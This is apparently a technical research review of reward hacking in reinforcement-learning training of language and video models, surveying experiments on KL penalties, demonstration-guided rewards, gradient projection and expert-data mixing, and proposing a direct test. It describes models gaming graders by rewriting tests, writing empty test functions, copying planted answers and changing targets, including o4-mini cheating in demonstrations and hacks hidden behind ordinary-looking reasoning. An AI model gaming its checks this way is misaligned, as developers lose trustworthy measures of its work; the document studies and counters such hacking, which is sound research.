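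The audited runs show that a little outside information can help a lot on this task. The audit correction uses the labels to lower the probability of responses found to be hacks, while trying to keep the overall acceptance rate unchanged. When the researchers audited only a quarter of the accepted responses, about 72 per run, correctness still reached 95.2 percent. Unlike an expert solution, an audit judges a response that the model has just written, so it can expose an exploit as soon as the model uses it.

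The demonstrations in these runs deliberately included hacks, and supervised training ended before GRPO began, so the runs did not test mixing clean expert data into reinforcement learning. The two-response model suggests that including correct solutions in a joint loss might work much better here. A correct answer gets the same reward as a copied hint, so once honest attempts rarely fail, the reward gap is close to zero and even a small weight on the expert data would exceed it.

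## Experiments with learned reward models

When a policy trains against a reward model, its responses often improve at first, as rated by a better judge. With more training they get worse, although the reward model's ratings keep rising. This overoptimisation can happen without any single trick. For example, a reward model may rate longer answers higher because the longer answers in its training data were better. A policy that follows this pattern far enough writes answers that are much too long.

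Keeping the policy close to good examples is more likely to prevent reward hacking with a learned reward model than with a faulty test suite. The test suite has the same flaws throughout training, whereas a reward model becomes inaccurate mostly as the policy moves away from responses like those in the reward model's training data.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout a training run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold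 model. The experiment treats the gold score as the true reward, so it does not measure any disagreement between the gold model and real people.

They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(u - v\log d)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are fitted constants and the starting policy scores zero. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{u/v-1}$, with a height of $v\,d^*$. The score is back at zero when $d$ is $e$ times as large, or at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. With $u = 1$ and $v = 0.4$, numbers chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20 and has lost all its gains by about 148.

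Larger proxy models had a smaller $v$ and almost the same $u$, so their peaks came later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

All the starting policies had already received supervised training on human demonstrations, and they still overoptimised. Gao and colleagues did not try any without that training, so their results can't show whether the demonstrations delayed the peak.

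Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training earlier. A stronger penalty also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, with no measurable gain in the gold score. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

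### What later work confirmed and revised

The same formula fits DPO-type methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found that the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for one known bias, answer length, did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

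Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, cannot exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

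Here $K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are good. If $p = 1$, a five-hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling set by the data by little more than a third, from about $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

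Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label the comparisons, and found that the peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2 percent of the variation, but $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the data hardly separate the two. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. Their experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so the rule still needs testing on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

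Evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, found that the penalty reduced reward hacking but slowed learning. After 400 training steps, the penalised model had reached only 0.72 accuracy on the rewarded task. The study compared the models at the same number of steps, so the penalised model may have hacked less only because it had learned less. Gao and colleagues' result suggests that stopping the unpenalised run sooner might have worked equally well.

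### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the objective that PPO-ptx maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first part is the reward model's rating $r$ minus a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text $z$.

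OpenAI added the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. It added the pretraining text because RLHF had made the model worse on public language benchmarks, which test skills such as question answering and reading comprehension. Strengthening the KL penalty instead of adding pretraining text would limit the changes that the reward is meant to produce. It would also give the model no direct training on other kinds of text, because the penalty applies to the model's responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning.

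The pretraining text made little difference to which responses people preferred. On prompts that customers had written for the older GPT-3 models, the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than the versions trained without pretraining text. InstructGPT shows that training can combine a supervised term with a reward, but it is not evidence about whether expert data prevents reward hacking, because pretraining text contains few expert solutions to the prompts and OpenAI added it to preserve the model's abilities.

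### Aiming for the demonstrations' score

A different use of demonstrations changes the reward itself. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, called their method Reward Calibration from Demonstration, or RCfD. For each prompt $x$, the reward model scores a demonstration $y_d$. The policy then writes its own response $y$, which the reward model also scores, and the policy receives

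$$R_{\text{RCfD}}(x,y) = -\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

Training maximises this quantity with PPO. If the demonstration scores 4, a response that scores 3 receives −1, one that scores 4 receives 0, and an exploit that scores 7 receives −9, so the policy no longer gains from extreme scores. RCfD uses only the demonstration's score and never trains the policy to reproduce the demonstration's text.

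Rita and colleagues first used an easily exploited reward: the average log-probability that a frozen copy of the language model Llama 2 gives to a continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With plain reinforcement learning, the model learned to write repetitive, unnatural sentences that scored −0.19, higher than real Wikipedia text. That score corresponds to a probability of about 83 percent for each token. With RCfD, the average reward came within 1 percent of the demonstrations' average, and another language model rated the text more natural than the untrained model's (0.32 against 0.20).

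In the second task, the policy continued positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Plain reinforcement learning earned nearly the highest possible reward, but the judge's naturalness score fell almost to zero. Text from RCfD was about as natural as text from supervised training and was more reliably positive. A well-chosen KL penalty also worked, reaching 0.94 for success and 0.73 for naturalness, but finding it took a search over many settings, and RCfD's main advantage in this task was avoiding that search.

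The third task was to summarise Reddit posts. The demonstrations were generated summaries that annotators had preferred to an alternative, so they were not expert writing. The last two rows add a reward for brevity:

| Training | Reward model's score | Length in tokens | Naturalness (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Starting model | 0.45 | 115 | 0.94 |
| Supervised training only | 0.03 | 44 | 0.50 |
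| Plain reinforcement learning | 5.64 | 95 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 | 0.96 |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning with a tuned brevity reward | 4.68 | 50 | 0.94 |
| RCfD with a brevity reward | 4.23 | 39 | 0.96 |

Plain reinforcement learning did not overoptimise on this task, perhaps because the reward model was good, so RCfD had nothing to prevent. As the table shows, RCfD aims for the demonstrations' score of about 4.1, even though the policy could reach 5.64. Mediocre demonstrations would therefore set a mediocre target. The method also needs a demonstration for every training prompt.

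A model can reach the target score without matching the behaviour in the demonstrations. Without the brevity reward, RCfD reached that score with summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations. Adding the brevity reward brought the summaries to the same length as the demonstrations, and Rita and colleagues did not have to tune the balance between the two rewards.

RCfD would not help when the reward is a pass/fail test. If the demonstration passes and scores 1, the formula gives 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure. This is the original reward minus 1, so every GRPO advantage stays the same, and training would reinforce an exploit that passes as strongly as before.

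### A supervised loss for video generators

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a method much closer to a joint loss. It used video and image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Supervised training adds noise to a real video and teaches the network to predict that noise.

Their method, DDRL, keeps this supervised loss during reinforcement learning. In the notation used for language models, it maximises

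$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\lambda\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-Z}{\beta}\right)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta), \qquad \lambda(s) = -e^{-s}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the examples, $\beta$ sets how strongly they restrain the policy, and $Z$ is a kind of average reward. The usual KL penalty takes its average over the policy's own output. This one takes it over the data:

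$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

Training cannot change the first term. The second term, including its minus sign, is an SFT loss on whole responses. For a diffusion model, the noise-prediction loss replaces the SFT loss.

Ye and colleagues proved that the best policy is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so a response that never occurs in the data for a prompt gets zero probability, however high its reward. In the two-response model, the hack disappears because $\lambda$ turns its reward advantage $D$ into $1 - e^{-D/\beta}$, which is always less than the supervised term's weight of 1. But in practice, Ye and colleagues left out $\lambda$ and used GRPO-style advantages. Without $\lambda$, the hack's advantage can exceed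 the supervised term's weight, so the proof does not cover the algorithm they ran.

The DDRL experiments trained two versions of NVIDIA's video model Cosmos2.5, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, using about a million GPU hours. They compared DDRL with two baselines, DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, and FlowGRPO, which has the usual one. After 256 iterations, voters preferred the original model's videos to those of either baseline. DanceGRPO's were garish and over-stylised, and FlowGRPO's were blurry and jittery. DDRL's videos beat the original model's in 32 percent of comparisons and lost in 16 percent, with the rest tied.

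To make the main comparison fairer to the baselines, Ye and colleagues halved the training to 128 iterations and spent over 15 percent of their computing on tuning the baselines. These are the results for the smaller model, generating videos from text, with a reward model called VideoAlign. The last column is the share of votes that each method won against DDRL minus the share that it lost:

| Training | VideoAlign score | Vote margin against DDRL (points) |
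|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.408 | −22.9 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 0 |

DanceGRPO earned the highest proxy reward, but people preferred DDRL's videos. VideoAlign averages three scores, and DanceGRPO raised the average partly by sacrificing how well the videos matched the prompt. That score fell from 1.69 to 1.50, while DDRL raised all three.

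Voters preferred DDRL's videos in all 24 comparisons, by margins of 3 to 23 points. The comparisons covered two model sizes, two reward models and two kinds of input. The smallest margins could be due to chance, since the roughly 9,600 votes would come to about 400 per comparison if spread evenly. The voters were 15 researchers, about half of whom co-wrote the paper. They did not know which method had made which video, but someone familiar with the methods might recognise the one behind an over-stylised video.

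The examples in DDRL's supervised loss came from the dataset that NVIDIA had already used to fine-tune the model. All the methods therefore started from a model trained on that dataset, but only DDRL kept using it. This is some of the most direct evidence that keeping expert data in the objective after supervised training can reduce hacking. The methods also differed in details such as how many denoising steps they trained on, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the expert data.

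Another experiment suggests that the examples need not come from an expert. Ye and colleagues trained an image generator to render written text correctly, using the original model's own pictures in the supervised loss, though these often contained misspelt text. Accuracy still rose from 0.566 to 0.823, close to FlowGRPO's 0.845, and voters preferred DDRL's images by 22 points. The protection against reward hacking must have come from staying close to the original style, since the pictures could not teach the model to spell.

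### What carries over to language models

The supervised loss has a direct counterpart in language models, and Ye and colleagues say their proof applies there too. Their explanation of why the usual KL penalty failed may also apply. When they increased FlowGRPO's KL penalty tenfold, the measured divergence levelled off, but noise textures still appeared in later videos. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, quality depended only on how far the policy had moved. Ye and colleagues argue that in their case the policy had drifted toward images that were rare in the reference model's training data, which made the penalty unreliable. Rita and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment suggests a similar weakness in language models. A frozen model gave very high probabilities to repetitive nonsense, and a KL penalty based on such a model would penalise it only slightly.

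The kind of hacking is a bigger difference. Garish colours and blur affect the whole video, so a loss that pulls the output towards real videos counteracts them directly. A program that tampers with its tests may differ from an expert's solution in only a few lines, so most of the supervised loss would be computed on text that the two share.

The training data also covered the test prompts unusually well. Ye and colleagues describe both as drawn from the same distribution. A developer can't count on that match when a coding model encounters a new environment.

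The experiments were too short to show whether DDRL prevents reward hacking or only delays it. When Ye and colleagues doubled DDRL's training to 256 iterations, its VideoAlign score rose from 0.604 to 0.627 and voters saw no decline in quality. Both baselines showed severe reward hacking by then, so DDRL at least postponed the problem, but a weak pull towards the data could still fail to prevent it in a much longer run.

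## Experiments with exploitable tests and answer checks

A faulty test suite rewards the same exploit throughout training. Several recent experiments trained language models of three or four billion parameters against a grader with a deliberate loophole, then scored the results with a sound grader. To prevent reward hacking, they used demonstrations, a few clean training steps or the model's own earlier behaviour. None of them added an SFT loss on expert solutions to the reinforcement learning, so each provides only partial evidence on whether mixing in expert data prevents reward hacking.

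### Demonstrations as part of the reward

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) compared using the same demonstrations before reinforcement learning with using them during it, and got very different results. Their task, Countdown-Code, is a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For 2, 29 and 54 with a target of 56, a correct answer is 29 + 54/2. The prompt contains a file for the answer and a file with the test that checks it. The model must return both files and leave the test unchanged, but the training reward is computed with the returned test, so a model can earn full reward by rewriting it. Damani and colleagues also ran each answer against the original test. Their hacking rate is the average difference between the two scores across all responses.

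Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was first fine-tuned on demonstrations by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10 percent of which tampered with the test. The resulting model rarely hacked but struggled to solve the puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised its hacking rate above 96 percent, whether the KL coefficient was 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

Their own method, VARL, trains a second network, called a discriminator, alongside the policy. The discriminator reads the two returned files and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from a demonstration and not from the policy. The reward is

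$$R = \text{pass} \times D$$

where "pass" is 1 if the response passes the hackable test and 0 otherwise. With this reward the hacking rate was 1 percent. True accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, close to that of a model trained on the original test.

An ideal discriminator would give a response $y$ the score

$$D(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y) + \pi(y)}$$

where $\rho(y)$ is how often the demonstrations contain it and $\pi(y)$ is how often it occurs among the policy's passing responses. Suppose that all the policy's passing responses now tamper with the test, and treat all tampering as one response. Its score is $0.1/(0.1 + 1) \approx 0.09$, while an honest solution scores nearly 1. The exploit therefore loses most of its reward as it spreads, which never happens with a fixed test suite. The training curve fits this explanation: hacking rose at around step 30 and soon fell back to near zero.

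The protection also depends on how GRPO scales advantages. The standard formula divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels differences in scale. If one response in a group of eight tampers and the other seven fail, the tampering gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earns 1 or 0.09. Damani and colleagues left the division out, so cutting the reward from 1 to 0.09 cuts the advantage from +0.875 to about +0.08. They also tried adding $D$ to the test result instead of multiplying. A detected hack then kept its full point for passing, and the method worked less well on this task.

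This experiment comes closest to directly testing whether mixing in expert data prevents reward hacking. Both kinds of reinforcement learning started from the same fine-tuned model, and the demonstrations prevented hacking only while they remained part of training. But VARL uses the demonstrations to lower the reward for hacking, whereas a joint loss leaves that reward unchanged and makes the expert solutions more likely. A discriminator can also easily recognise a rewritten test file, but it might miss a subtler exploit. Training was also short, at about 117 updates (one pass through 15,000 prompts, with 128 prompts per update). Damani and colleagues say their results do not imply that VARL will always prevent hacking.

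### Clean steps that fix the direction of later training

Clean examples could also restrict how reinforcement learning can change the network. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a workshop paper they describe as a preliminary study. They call the method trusted-direction gradient alignment.

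Each layer of a network multiplies its input by matrices of weights. If training changes one of these matrices by $\Delta W$, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the change into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Piece $i$ responds to inputs along $v_i$ and moves the output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. A few strong pieces often account for most of what training achieved.

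The method begins with a small number of supervised steps on clean data. It decomposes the resulting change in each matrix and keeps the output directions $u_1, \dots, u_K$ of the $K$ strongest pieces. During reinforcement learning, it replaces every gradient $G$, the change that would raise the reward fastest, with

$$G' = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

The columns of $U$ are the trusted directions. Multiplying by $U^{\top}$ measures how far the gradient points along each one, $\Lambda$ weights each by its share of the total strength, and $U$ turns the result back into a change to the matrix. Suppose a layer has two outputs and the single trusted direction is (0.8, 0.6). A gradient of (1, −1) has a component of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 along that direction, so the method replaces the gradient with 0.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.16, 0.12) and discards the rest. Reinforcement learning can still change which inputs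 move the output along the trusted direction.

Deng and colleagues got the idea from comparing an honest training run with a hacking one. They measured how closely the strongest output direction at step 20 matched the one at step 80, where 1 means identical. The honest run averaged about 0.8, and the hacking run was about 0.2 lower, with some layers below 0.1. Training therefore changed direction more in the hacking run, though this does not establish that the change caused the hacking.

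Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 maths problems with a loophole taken from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), in which each prompt starts with the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. They measured the true reward on held-out problems without the loophole. They also tested gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), two methods that steer training towards solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect.

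| Training | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Projection, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, and by the end of the second epoch (pass through the training problems), the model solved none of them without the planted answer. The projected runs kept almost all of their true reward.

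However, the second epoch may have ended just before the projection began to fail. If the stated batch size counts responses, as it does in common GRPO software, each step used 2,048 responses. At eight responses per problem, an epoch is about 95 steps, so the last column describes the models at about step 190. Deng and colleagues report that the runs with $K=5$ and $K=10$ stayed free of hacking until step 200, and that the run with $K=1$ had not reached the hacking level of proxy reward by step 400. They mostly say that the method "delays" hacking, which is all the evidence supports.

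Wang and colleagues made the planted answer harder to use by replacing it with a calculation, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12, and then with longer ones. The reward rose more slowly when the calculation was harder, but every run ended near full reward. Someone who stopped the slowest run early could easily have concluded that the model would not hack.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the projection itself. The paper describes a warm-up of clean supervised steps only for the projected runs and does not say whether the other methods had one. If the projected runs kept the weights from the warm-up, they may have started reinforcement learning already better at mathematics or more inclined to work problems out. A fair comparison would give every method the same warm-up and include a projection onto randomly chosen directions. Any projection onto one or ten directions discards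 most of the gradient, so it could slow hacking just by slowing learning.

The paper reports no repeated runs either. With 1,498 test problems, a score near 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.013, so the differences among the three projected runs could be due to chance. The collapse to zero is far too large for that. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 0.505, only slightly lower than with projection, but a developer would need a test without the loophole to know when to stop.

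The experiment is only indirect evidence about mixing in expert data, because the clean examples determine the trusted directions and then play no further part in training. If the model finds a way to copy the ID using only those directions, nothing pulls it back towards the clean examples. A larger $K$ gives the model more directions in which to find such a way.

### An anchor in the model's own earlier behaviour

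A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's request, such as "You are a helpful assistant." *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, the character it shows when no system prompt tells it how to behave, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. If so, hacking learned under one system prompt could spread to others by changing the default persona.

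Their method, persona-preserving regularisation, tries to keep the default persona as it was. The model does its reinforcement learning under one system prompt, $s_{\text{train}}$, and pays a KL penalty for changing its behaviour under the default prompt, $s_0$, which has no system message:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta; s_{\text{train}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\big)\Big]$$

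An ordinary KL penalty would apply under $s_{\text{train}}$, to the same responses that the reward is meant to change. Here the reward and the penalty apply under different prompts, and they interact only because the model uses the same weights for both.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Each problem says that the grader will call a function named `run_tests()`. The flawed grader accepts a version of that function written by the model, as long as it runs without an error, so an empty test earns as much as a correct solution. The training prompt described the model as an expert Python programmer. The researchers then tested the models on 150 new problems under four system prompts, including one that forbade reward hacking. The accuracy column averages the four prompts, and the other columns give the percentage of all responses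 that hacked:

| Training | Accuracy | Hacking: programmer prompt | Hacking: no system prompt | Hacking: "helpful assistant" | Hacking: prompt forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | 44.0 | 49.8 | 41.8 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 42.7 | 23.3 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

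Each row for a trained model averages three runs. The hacking rate includes only responses that write their own passing test and get the problem wrong, so it excludes those that write such a test but also solve the problem. A single hack among 450 responses would give the 0.2 percent rate.

Both KL methods stopped the hacking, but the ordinary penalty also removed most of GRPO's accuracy gain. This may be because it limits any divergence from the starting model, which in Wang and colleagues' maths experiments rose in much the same way whether the model was hacking or learning without hacking. The comparison slightly favours Zhao and colleagues' own method, though, because they tried it at four strengths, from 0.01 to 1, but report the ordinary penalty only at 0.05. A weaker ordinary penalty might have kept more accuracy, or it might have failed to prevent hacking, as happened in most of Golechha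 and colleagues' runs at 0.02. Accuracy also varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to four points for these two methods.

Persona-preserving regularisation kept hacking at or below 0.7 percent under the four test prompts at every regularisation strength. Under a fifth prompt, which described the loophole and encouraged the model to use it, the model still hacked in 7.6 percent of responses at the weakest strength. Stronger regularisation reduced this rate but also lowered accuracy.

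Surprisingly, the penalty stopped hacking under the training prompt, where it does not directly apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it makes the model less likely to try the exploit in any context, so reinforcement learning has fewer exploits to reinforce. That would fit with the original model never hacking in testing, since exploits were apparently rare to begin with.

The anchor in these runs is the model's own earlier behaviour. The original Qwen3-4B was not an expert and solved only about 40 percent of the problems, but it was a useful anchor because it did not hack. If it had, the penalty would have helped preserve the hacking. This kind of anchor also can't teach the model to solve harder problems, which is one way expert data could make hacking less attractive.

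### What replayed examples did in supervised training

Zhao and colleagues did mix good examples into training in another experiment, but with supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models on demonstrations of reward hacking under the "helpful assistant" prompt. In some runs, they added *replay*: responses that the original model had written with no system prompt. They then gave the models new programming problems with some of the tests visible, and counted solutions written to fit only those tests:

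| Model | Replay | Hacking under the training prompt (%) | Average under other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 86.7 | 25.0 |

Replay greatly reduced hacking under the other prompts, but under the prompt where the models had learned to hack, Llama's rate was almost unchanged and Qwen's rose. The models had learned from the good examples to behave well in one context and from the bad examples to hack in another. A developer who tested only without the training prompt would have thought the hacking was mostly gone.

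A small calculation in the theory section assumed that expert data have no effect on prompts they do not cover. In this experiment, good behaviour spread to many prompts that the replayed responses did not include, but not to the one where training taught the opposite. That training used demonstrations of hacking, which are a stronger push than an occasional success in reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether replay would stop a model from discovering a loophole by itself.

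### When a model never finds the loophole

The absence of hacking in a protected training run is informative only if the model would have hacked without the protection. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, shows that it isn't safe to assume this. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own faulty grader, and a separate secure grader checked whether a solution worked. The problem descriptions contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that a model could use to work out the exploits.

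The group tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the training settings and the mixture of exploits, and gave some models feedback and a second attempt. Even so, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure graders' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that gap were honest attempts with bugs that the faulty grader missed.

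Zhao and colleagues' Qwen3-4B, from the same family, was hacking in about half its responses after 200 updates. The problems it was given named the function it had to replace to hack, which probably made the exploit much easier to find. If someone had added expert data to EleutherAI's runs and seen little hacking, they could have wrongly credited the expert data, since the model hardly used the loophole without it.

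Models that are about equally able to hack can differ in how often they do it unprompted. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

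Hacking can appear later in training even when a large early sample contains none. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on some kinds of exploit and repeatedly tested it on others. On four of the kinds left out of training, covering 62 problems, the model never hacked at the first three test points, each with 64 attempts per problem, or almost 4,000 in total. By the last test point, it hacked in 44 percent of attempts on the same problems. The training consisted of examples of hacking, so the speed of the rise is weak evidence of how fast hacking would rise in reinforcement learning.

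Early hacks can also be hard to recognise from the model's reasoning. At the second test point, EleutherAI found four hacks, and the reasoning in three of them contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". Ordinary-looking reasoning led to code that happened to fool the grader. References to exploiting the grader became common only after hacking had become frequent.

### The missing direct test

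A search found no experiment that adds clean expert solutions to reinforcement learning with a known loophole and varies the mixing weight. One may exist, but the published work described here does not settle whether mixing in expert data prevents reward hacking. Most of what is needed to run such an experiment is already available.

The experiment first needs a loophole that the unprotected model reliably finds, such as those in the LeetCode problems and the planted maths answers. The loophole need not affect every problem. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues put the answer in only about a quarter of the training problems, and the model still learned to use it where it was present. Moya and colleagues proved that the hacking cannot be detected from the faulty grader's own records, so a second grader without the loophole must score the responses.

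Every run should start from the same model, already fine-tuned on the same clean expert solutions. The control run would then continue with reinforcement learning alone, while the others would keep the expert solutions in a joint loss. Without that shared start, a difference in hacking might only reflect what the model learned from the solutions before reinforcement learning. A further run that replaces the expert solutions in the joint loss with the model's own earlier responses would also help. If those responses prevent hacking equally well, the benefit comes from keeping the model close to its starting point rather than from the expertise.

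The two-response calculation suggests which mixing weights to try. If honest attempts succeed 38 percent of the time, as they did for Qwen3-4B under the programmer prompt before training, GRPO would need a weight $\mu$ of about 0.56 to stop a rare hack from becoming more common. If honest attempts succeeded 90 percent of the time, a weight of about 0.25 would be enough. The calculation is too simple to give exact values, but a test that stopped at 0.1 could miss the weights large enough to prevent hacking. Weights this large may also harm the model's ordinary performance, so experimenters should report true accuracy alongside the hacking rate for each run.

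Some exploitable prompts should have no expert solutions, and some should contain a different loophole. Comparing results on these prompts with results on the prompts that have expert solutions would show whether honest behaviour generalises or whether, as in Zhao and colleagues' replay experiment, the model learns to hack only where good examples are absent.

An experiment can distinguish delay from prevention only if its runs last much longer than the unprotected model takes to hack. In the two-response calculation, an expert weight at 90 percent of the level needed for prevention makes a rare hack grow ten times more slowly. If the unprotected model hacks within 50 steps, a protected run of 200 steps would be too short to rule out that delay. Experiments also need repeated runs, because whether a model finds an exploit depends partly on chance. If three out of three runs show no hacking,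 the chance that a run learns to hack could still be as high as 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit below 10 percent would take 29 runs, all without hacking.

Researchers could test this with less compute by introducing the exploit deliberately. They could train a copy of the model until it hacks in, for example, 1 percent of responses, then continue reinforcement learning with expert data mixed in. If the hacking dies out, the expert data are outweighing the reward for it. If it spreads, the original model showed no hacking under the same training only because it had not found the exploit often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

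Experiments could begin with Moya and colleagues' digit task, which takes little compute because its model is very small. The task has a loophole that the model reliably learns to exploit under GRPO. Researchers would need to add a loss on correct solutions throughout GRPO training and compare several weights for that loss, including zero. They could start one set of runs from the existing mixture of demonstrations and another from the same mixture without the copied hints.

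## When the expert data themselves contain the exploit

A direct test needs clean expert solutions, which can be hard to get. The expert is usually a stronger language model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning and may have learned to cheat during that training. Training a new model on its responses can teach the new model to cheat too. Moya and colleagues deliberately put copied hints into their demonstrations, but in *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) got demonstrations containing cheats they had not asked for.

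Khalifa and colleagues built the number puzzle that Damani and colleagues also used, in which the model returns the test along with its answer. A model can cheat by rewriting the test or by changing the target to a number it can reach. A program can check each answer exactly against the original puzzle with little computation. Khalifa and colleagues kept that check out of training and used it only to count hacks, meaning responses that pass the returned test without solving the original puzzle. They report hacking rates on the puzzle as shares of all responses.

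They first trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO alone, making five passes through 4,000 puzzles. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at solving the puzzles instead.

### How cheats get through the filter

Khalifa and colleagues then prepared expert data in the usual way. They collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini, each with a summary of its reasoning, and kept the 15,599 that passed their returned tests. About 1.2 percent of these traces, or roughly 190, were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

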